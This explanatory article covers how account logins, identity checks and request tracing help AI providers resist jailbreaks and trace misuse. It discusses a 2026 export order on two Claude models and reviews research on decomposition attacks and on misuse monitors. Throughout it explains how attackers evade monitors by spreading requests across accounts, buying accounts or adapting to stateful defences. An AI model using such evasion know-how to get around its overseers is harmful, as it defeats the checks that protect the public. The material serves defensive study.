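# Using logins and user identification to protect AI models and trace attacks to users

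## How a login ties a model's requests to a person

Few people who use a large AI model run it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies keep their models on servers and give access over the internet, through either a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive replies. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can require users to log in, record what each account requests, find out who is behind an account, and ban, sue or report people who misuse the model. AI companies rely on these measures for security because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not always work.

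People often confuse authentication with identity verification, but a provider can do either without the other. Authentication establishes that whoever is connecting holds the credential for an account, such as a password, a passkey or a key. Identity verification establishes which real person or organisation is behind the account, usually from a government ID and a live photo.

### Why refusals need help

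A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should refuse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes it from prompt injection, in which a model or an application treats an attacker's text as instructions. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so tracing the request leads to an account the attacker controls. But an attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI assistant later reads, in which case tracing the request leads to the victim's account.

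A model's reply depends on the text of the current conversation and anything the provider adds to it. If someone asks for help with a weapon in forty separate chats and the model refuses each time, the forty-first chat contains no record of those attempts. The provider's logs may record them, but the logs only help if something marks all forty-one requests as coming from the same party.

Repeated attempts help attackers a good deal. *Fair ASR* (2026), a paper on comparing jailbreak methods fairly, cites several recent results in which success depended strongly on how many attempts the attacker could make. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers wanted to find "universal" jailbreaks, meaning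 ones that work on more than 75% of the harmful test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 on average for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they warn that this does not guarantee security.

Good safeguards can evidently make repeated attacks hard even without account rules. But Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails with one model could try another, and a ban at one company doesn't apply at another.

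Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who submits many queries and adjusts each one based on earlier replies. The countermeasures they list include throttling, which slows a caller down after too many queries, and anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. Both work best when the provider can count queries per party, which it can't do if an attacker can appear as a new customer at every attempt.

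### From a request to a name

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway between the outside world and the model, where a login takes effect. The gateway authenticates callers, enforces rate limits and content policies, and bills for use. To find out who sent a request, an investigator has to work backwards from the gateway, tracing the request to a credential, the credential to an account, the account to a payment method or a device, and that to a legal person. This work is called attribution, which means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, which account, person or organisation was behind an attack. Confidence usually drops as the investigator moves from the request towards the person.

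A program normally identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that lets it use a model and determines which account is billed. Unless the provider adds other restrictions, the gateway accepts the key from anyone who has it, so a thief's requests are attributed to the key's owner. This happened in the case that led to Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys to its AI service.

A provider can also trace a request to a person only while it still has the log. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. If an attack is discovered after four months, the logs may no longer exist. Some OpenAI customers also have a zero data retention option, and OpenAI runs additional checks on each of their requests as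 it arrives, presumably because it will have little history to review later.

An account does not always represent one person. On an API, it often belongs to a company with many customers behind a single key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one end user. The developer makes the code by hashing the user's name or email address, which always produces the same code for the same input but does not reveal the input. OpenAI can then tell that one user sent two hundred suspicious requests without learning who it was. The developer keeps the name, so tracing a request to a named person takes records from both companies. One person who uses two apps may well look like two people. The identifier is optional, and OpenAI has to rely on the developer to assign it honestly.

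Some services that sit between developers and providers can pass the code along. For example, Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* feature tells OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta which of a developer's users a request belongs to. A reseller, which forwards its customers' requests to a model through its own accounts, has a strong incentive to leave the code out. If it does, the provider sees one busy account and cannot tell who is using it. Resale of this kind played a part in the copying of Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

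Payment and device details are easy to collect, but they are more useful for linking accounts to each other than for identifying the person behind them. If fifty accounts pay with one card, they probably have one owner. The owner's identity is still uncertain, since a card can be stolen, a family can share a laptop, and an office can share one network address. *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets a service treat an unexpected location or network address as a sign of possible fraud, but such signs cannot replace a password or another proper authentication factor. NIST also requires the service to assess how using these signs might harm honest users.

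The last link is to a legal person, and even a sound identity check there leaves gaps. The documents may be false, or someone may pass the check with their own documents and then give the account to somebody else. The account may belong to a company whose owners are hard to find. An employee of a front company may also be easy to identify while the government paying for the work remains hidden.

Ansari gives a rough estimate of how well "authenticated account identity and request tracing" protects against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as end user or the company that deploys the model. All four providers already use the technology. The study rates its protection as adequate in two of the twelve cases, partial in two and inadequate in two, and finds that it does not apply in the other six. These ratings are one researcher's judgements,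 though a second rater checked a sample of the study's readiness ratings and mostly agreed with them.

There is little research on accountability in AI services. Zhou and colleagues sorted 120 studies on the security of these services and found that 44.2% concentrated on whether the model behaves as its provider intends, a category that includes jailbreaks. Another 13.3% fell into a category that combines accountability with whether customers get the model they pay for and with the availability and cost of the service.

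### Knowing it is the same party, and knowing who

NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the most detailed public account of how sure a service can be of its users. They bind US federal agencies, and other organisations may use them voluntarily. NIST describes successful authentication as reasonable assurance that the person using a service today is the one who used it before. The account identifier may be a pseudonym, so a service can recognise a returning user for years without knowing their name.

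Finding out the name is a separate process, which NIST calls identity proofing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps. The service first collects enough evidence to single out one individual (resolution), then confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate (validation), and finally confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant (verification). In everyday use, "identity verification" covers all three.

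NIST grades the two processes separately, by authentication assurance level (AAL) and identity assurance level (IAL).

| Level | Authentication (AAL): is it the same party? | Identity proofing (IAL): who is the party? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not a level in the guidelines | No need to link the account to a real person |
| 1 | One factor is enough, for instance a password | The service checks name, birth date and similar details against reliable records, and takes steps to tie them to the applicant |
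| 2 | Two different factors, for instance a password and a code from a device | More evidence, and stricter checks that the applicant is its rightful owner; possible remotely |
| 3 | Two factors, one of them a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device | A trained agent deals with the applicant directly in an on-site session and takes a biometric, such as a fingerprint |

A service picks a level from each column according to its risks. An account with a hardware passkey and no name attached would get "None" for identity proofing, no matter how hard it is to steal. If an account's owner showed a passport to open it but logs in with a reused password, the provider knows who the owner is but has little assurance that the owner is the person using the account now.

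The identity levels differ mainly in the attacks they are meant to stop. According to Temoshok and colleagues, IAL1 limits attacks that scale easily, such as software that opens accounts in bulk, and protects against invented identities. IAL2 adds protection against simple forgeries and stolen documents. IAL3 is meant to stop advanced forgery and more skilled deception. A remote check with a government ID and a live photo comes closest to IAL2, though a company's check would have to meet many detailed requirements to qualify. NIST changed the meaning of IAL1 in the current revision, so older documents that use the label can mislead.

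The NIST guidelines leave some gaps for AI services. They cover only natural persons, so they have no level for confirming a company's identity. NIST also states that they do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to APIs on a person's behalf, which account for much of the traffic to AI models. The levels address stolen logins but not ones that users choose to share. NIST makes users responsible for keeping their secrets, and concedes that in most cases there are "very few technical controls" that can detect and prevent deliberate sharing. An account holder who rents out a login defeats AAL3 about as well as AAL1, though the device adds some inconvenience.

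### What a provider does with accounts

A provider can use accounts to shut out some people altogether or to reserve certain abilities for users it has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. Identity is only part of the decision to grant access. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer page, that applying or verifying an identity does not by itself give access to its specialist hacking models. The company approves a particular person, service or project for a particular model.

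Accounts also allow linking, which means connecting a user's activity over time. A single question about a software flaw is usually harmless, but the same question may be part of an attack if it follows thirty others about one hospital's network. Judging a request together with the same user's earlier requests is called stateful detection. It doesn't require the user's name, only assurance that the requests come from the same user.

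Once a provider has tied requests to a user, it can restrict or ban that user, or take them to court. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes typical penalties at an imaginary AI developer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a member of staff reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI describes its own penalties in *Safety checks*, a guide to the controls introduced with GPT-5, which mainly concern biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay replies to a single end user while it runs more checks, or permanently block that user's safety identifier. It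 currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

These uses need different information from the chain. Linking works with a pseudonym. A lawsuit or a police report needs a name, or at least records from which a court or the police can get one. To enforce a ban, the provider must notice when the same person signs up again, but it does not have to know who that person is. This requires an identifier that a person cannot easily have two of. NIST's resolution step, which ties a claimed identity to one unique individual, works better for this than an email address. OpenAI leaves the same problem to developers, telling them that its blocks are effective only if blocked users cannot simply open a new account.

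Innocent users can also lose access. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and it lets customers ask support to restore access early. If a customer has not set up identifiers for its users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation for one user's actions.

### What a ban costs an attacker

Accounts make jailbreaking dearer, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *q* in usage fees. With probability *d* the attempt leads the provider to ban the account, and a new account costs *a*. An average attempt then costs *q* + *d*·*a*. It takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, so the expected cost of a success is

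(*q* + *d*·*a*) / *p*.

Without bans, this reduces to *q*/*p*, the average effort divided by the success rate. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks over several turns of conversation, uses that ratio to compare defences.

Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds (*p* = 0.01), one in five leads to a ban (*d* = 0.2), and each attempt costs ten cents (*q* = $0.10). Without bans, a success costs $10. With bans, if a new account costs $5, the average attempt costs $1.10 and a success costs $110. If a new account costs $200, perhaps because it requires a convincing set of identity documents, the average attempt costs $40.10 and a success costs $4,010, of which only $10 is usage fees.

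At either price, the attacker loses *d*/*p* accounts per success, or twenty. If the provider accepts each real person only once, the attacker needs about twenty people, which may be harder to arrange than the money. The main argument for making accounts hard to replace is that an honest user goes through the check only once, while an attacker has to repeat it for each lost account. Its weakness is that an honest user whom the provider bans by mistake may find a second account just as hard to get.

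Clymer and colleagues build the same idea into their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, but they count in hours instead of dollars. Their hypothetical developer pays a team to attack the safeguards. When an account would have been banned, the developer tells the team and adds time to their score instead of closing the account. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. They assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. At $4,010 each, that person could pay for at most seven successes, an expense that would be negligible for a government.

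The result depends heavily on *p*. If the attacker has already found a universal jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues define it, that works on three requests out of four, the expected cost of an answer at $200 per account drops from $4,010 to about $53. Bans therefore add much more protection when the model refuses most of the attacker's requests than when it complies with most of them.

The formula also makes assumptions that won't hold for real attackers and providers. It treats attempts as independent, with a fixed chance of success, but attackers learn from failures and providers fix the weaknesses they find. It also omits the cost of the first account, which matters little here. More seriously, it assumes that bans take effect at once. If the provider reacts slowly and an account survives 500 attempts on average instead of five, *d* falls to 0.002, and a success costs $50 even when accounts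 cost $200. A provider that bans cheap accounts quickly can therefore be better protected than one that bans expensive accounts slowly.

The last assumption is that attackers can't buy cheap second-hand accounts and must open each new one themselves. The value of *a* is the lowest price at which an attacker can get a working account from anyone. If someone sells verified accounts for $5, the expected cost returns to $110, however hard the identity check is to beat.

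## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its Claude models from every foreign national in the world, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Such an order is harder to carry out than a ban on a particular user, which requires a provider to recognise someone it has already dealt with.

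### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the reply when they detect a potentially harmful hacking task.

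Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past these safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two different accounts of the next day. An administration official said officials had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

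The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

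The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

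Fable 5 came back with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary security standard for the industry.

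### What the government feared

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The jailbreak made this more worrying because Fable was open to the public and only its safeguards kept ordinary users from using the abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it.

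The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Anthropic and the administration had also disagreed earlier about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

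The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged something the statement had left out, which was that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had by then run the same task on other models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

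Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the report.

The government has given less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. That assessment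 is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the emergency was mainly about who already had access to Mythos.

### Anthropic's case for safeguards that sometimes fail

Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it did not claim that Fable was. It expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its strategy, which it calls defence in depth, is to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or require a lot of resources to develop, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that succeed.

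Anthropic keeps jailbreaks narrow partly by setting its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, including some from honest users. These requests form a buffer around the dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers obtains something of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made this buffer much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's technique falls within the buffer.

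Since 9 June, Anthropic has required requests to Mythos-class models and the replies to be kept for 30 days, even for organisations whose contracts had let them use Claude with no retention. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, can only be detected across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

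This is a reasonable answer to ordinary attackers, who care about cost and the risk of a ban. It is weaker against the attacker Lutnick named, a military-intelligence service, which can pay for an expensive jailbreak and for the accounts it loses along the way. Monitoring also happens after the fact. Closing an account does not take back a working exploit the model has already produced, so the logs' usefulness depends on how much of the attack remains when someone reads them.

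The June episode also did not really test the monitoring, because Amazon reported its own technique to Anthropic. If Moussouris is right that the requests resembled everyday defensive work, a monitoring system would have been unlikely to flag them, and flagging them may not have been necessary.

The government's position was weak because it had no better safeguard to offer. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, but many security experts told the press that no known method provides them. Commerce eventually accepted what looks much like defence in depth: a classifier that nearly always stops one bypass technique, more searching for weaknesses, and reports of malicious activity.

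Anthropic has since loosened the retention rule, under pressure from customers rather than the government. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found it hard to use models whose maker stored their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement Anthropic announced in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, but the warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

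That suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using its key or an employee misusing its account. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the warnings would go to the people under suspicion. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. While the new system rolls out, eligible customers can also use the Fable models with no retention for their internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page that lists the models under the 30-day rule. The real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But for now, Anthropic is doing without these customers' records, which it said it needed to find attacks spread over many requests.

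### Why a login could not carry out the order

On 12 June Anthropic said the "net effect" of the order was that it had to disable both models for all customers, but did not explain why. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote three days later, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and Herrera and Nolan reported the same. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June, writing that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

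A user's nationality is difficult to infer from an ordinary account. An email address does not show citizenship. A network address gives a rough location, which is enough to enforce a rule such as Anthropic's ban on use from within China, but the order applied according to citizenship, not location. It covered a Canadian engineer working in Texas but not an American on holiday in Toronto.

The order used the export rules' term "foreign person", which excludes lawful permanent residents as well as citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. So even a full identity check often would not have shown whether the order covered a user. A US driving licence does not prove citizenship, and the holder of a foreign passport may be a permanent resident, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic would have had to collect proof of immigration status from some users, which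 is a more sensitive document than most people expect to show a chatbot. The company had begun checking some users' IDs before June for other reasons, but it was not checking whether they could legally receive controlled exports.

The penalties left little room for mistakes. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If, for illustration, 50 million of them were foreign nationals and a check stopped 99.9% of those, 50,000 would still have got through, each one a possible violation.

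Business customers posed a separate problem because Anthropic often had no account for the individual user. A US company with a US address can have staff from thirty countries using one API key. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that people could reach the models without logging in directly. Companies had built Claude into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, and a foreign employee could use a controlled model through any of them, perhaps without knowing which model it was.

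Many customers also reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They log in with credentials from the cloud company, and under the retention rule Amazon and Google keep the conversations stored on their platforms. To sort these users by nationality, Anthropic would have needed the cloud company to ask its customer, and the customer to ask its employees. The safety identifiers that some providers use to trace abuse would not have helped, because these codes hide a user's nationality along with their name.

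Anthropic and its partners could probably have built some of this in several months, but they had less than a day. When Commerce eased the controls on 26 June, it approved whole organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so that nobody had to check each user's nationality.

Even a perfect nationality check would have been poorly suited to the danger. Amazon's technique would have worked just as well for an American. A foreign intelligence service could have used an American's account, whether stolen, rented or opened by a front company. The order also shut out security teams in allied countries and some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the flaw. None of the published conditions for lifting the controls required Anthropic to find out anyone's nationality.

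### Legal duties to identify customers

Banks have long had to verify their customers and screen them against lists of suspects, a practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. The first serious proposals to extend it to AI concerned the companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, argued that US controls on chip exports had a gap, because foreign developers who could not buy advanced chips could still rent them through the cloud. It proposed that cloud companies verify customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, which is easier than recalling a chip after it has been sold.

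The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud infrastructure companies to determine which customers were foreign, verify those customers' identities, and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule.

Neither scheme would have done much about a jailbreak of Fable. Egan and Heim aimed to catch people who train powerful models, but someone who jailbreaks an existing model may need only a few hundred requests, far below any sensible threshold. The 2024 proposal also covered smaller customers, but it applied to whoever rented the servers. When someone uses Claude, that customer is often Anthropic or another company between the user and the server provider.

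The June order came closer to imposing KYC on a model provider than either proposal did, although Commerce did not call it that or prescribe any method of checking. Its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never get the model's weights, the numbers that would let them run a copy.

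The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough. The export rules already allow a company to give a foreigner in the United States the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat with a model into a controlled release.

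Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory, under which particular answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. Under that theory, a provider can comply by blocking those answers for everyone, without knowing who is asking. The order instead treated all access as an export, which means a provider has to know every user's status before the first prompt. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew it a week later.

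Congress may settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending at the end of June. The bill would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. If it became law and Commerce applied it to models, providers would need a reliable way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, though the bill itself would not require them to check passports.

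The administration's own framework, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, asks for much less. It invites developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release and to agree with officials on trusted partners for early use. Participation is voluntary, and the order covers the model and its first users, not the identity of everyone who later opens an account. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected further rules on the release of frontier models, and that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of a model if they did not take part voluntarily. In his opening statement at the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of transparent rules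 that apply to everyone.

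## Experiments in linking requests and outputs to one user

Anthropic keeps logs for 30 days because some attacks show up only across many requests. Since 2019, researchers have been testing how well a service can find such attacks, first with image classifiers and later with language models. Their results depend heavily on whether the service can tell which requests come from the same user.

### Near-duplicate pictures

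An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "dog" or "lorry". An attacker can often alter a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing but the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier runs on a company's servers, the attacker sees only its answers and has to work by trial and error, submitting thousands of versions of one picture that barely differ. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that looks for these runs of near-duplicates. It works in four steps:

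1. The service stores each account's recent pictures as lists of 256 numbers. A small neural network produces the lists, and it gives similar pictures similar numbers even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them.
2. When a new picture arrives, the service finds the 50 stored pictures from the same account that are closest to it and averages their distances.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service treats the account as an attacker's. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.
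4. The service clears the account's history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out what triggered the ban.

The researchers tried two known attacks on a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures. Both attacks succeeded every time, because the experiment let them continue after each detection. In practice, the attacker would have lost an account at each detection, so the number of detections is the important result. One attack took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other took about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both averaged about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 stored pictures to compare with the new one. At $5 per account, the cheaper attack would cost about $1,440 in accounts for a single altered picture.

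The 0.1% false-alarm rate was measured on a stream of unrelated pictures, so the rate may be higher for honest customers who send near-duplicates all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Chen and his co-authors also acknowledged that their method cannot detect an attacker who practises on a separate model and never queries the real one.

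According to *Blacklight* (2020), the defence detects only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to defences of this kind, including the one proposed in *Blacklight*, can defeat them almost every time.

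### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Some attacks on language models also consist of many near-identical requests, and a similar detector could catch those. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that look harmless on their own, gets an answer to each, and combines the answers elsewhere. This is harder to detect because the questions may have almost no words in common.

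Suppose a school competition requires pupils to design a paper bridge without help, and an AI provider has agreed that its model will not design entries. A pupil asks the model for a winning design, and it refuses. The pupil then asks five other questions: how to fold paper to make it stiff, which frame shape suits a 40-centimetre gap, where a weight in the middle strains a bridge most, which glue holds paper best, and how to cut long strips from ten sheets. The model answers these because they are ordinary questions, and the pupil combines the answers into a design at home.

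If all five questions come from one account, a monitor could compare the account's history with the parts of a bridge design and raise an alarm at the third part, before the model has given the last two answers. The monitor would also stop a teacher who asks three of the same questions while preparing a lesson. But if the pupil uses five accounts and asks one question from each, every history contains only one part and the alarm never goes off.

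Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this kind of splitting helps an attacker. They cite the person who set off a car bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, who reportedly asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not directly how to build a bomb. In their experiment, the attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model splits the task and combines the answers, and the strong model supplies the knowledge.

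The researchers needed questions that the weak model could not answer and the strong one would refuse. They had an AI model write thousands of candidates and filtered out about 99% of them, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. Asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% of these right, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and the best form of splitting to 50.6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting did about as well as the best jailbreak (46.0% versus 46.7%). Splitting gave the attacker the largest advantage against the model that resisted jailbreaks best. The gains were smaller on a smaller set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those when asked directly.

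### Watching one account or conversation

Brown and his team then tested whether monitors could recognise the parts of split tasks. They scored monitors by AUC, which is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to spot unsafe requests, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

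The monitors performed better when they had access to a user's history. The researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a model used them together to classify the user as harmful or not. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, so the gain depends on the judge's ability to interpret the history. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones because harmless requests cannot push the important ones out of the record. Still, users who hid a few harmful requests among many harmless ones raised every monitor's false alarm rate.

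The timing of an alarm also matters, especially with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can send an email or run a program along the way. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) studied this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset of tasks split into three to thirteen requests. They had an AI model play the agent and, in each conversation, recorded when the agent first committed to something harmful and when it carried out the final goal. A useful alarm comes between these two moments.

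When the researchers allowed false alarms in up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks. But the best monitor raised its first alarm at a useful moment in only about half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often while the agent was still doing harmless preparation.

A false alarm rate of 10 per cent is also high. If a provider handled a million conversations a day and 100 of them were split attacks, a monitor that caught 95 of these would also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct. The provider could use the flags to choose conversations for a closer check, but it could not ban people based on the flags alone.

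Pramod and colleagues also tested their monitors on conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the better monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider deciding what to do about an account might reasonably disagree, because someone whose harmful request failed may try again.

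In another of their tests, monitors with prompts from the 2025 research behind DecomposedHarm concentrated on what the user and outside sources wrote. These monitors separated harmful split tasks from harmless ones well, with AUCs of around 0.95, but did little better than chance when the harmful instruction came from content the agent had read, such as an email. Monitors that concentrated on the agent's own actions handled both cases. In the email case, the account belongs to the victim, so an alarm should stop the agent without counting against the user.

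### Linking parts across accounts

All of these monitors need the parts of a harmful task to arrive in one conversation or account. Otherwise, a provider can try to link them by content. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the provider knows nothing reliable about who sent a request. They trained a small model, called an encoder, to turn each request into a point in an abstract space, so that parts of the same harmful task land close together even when they share few words.

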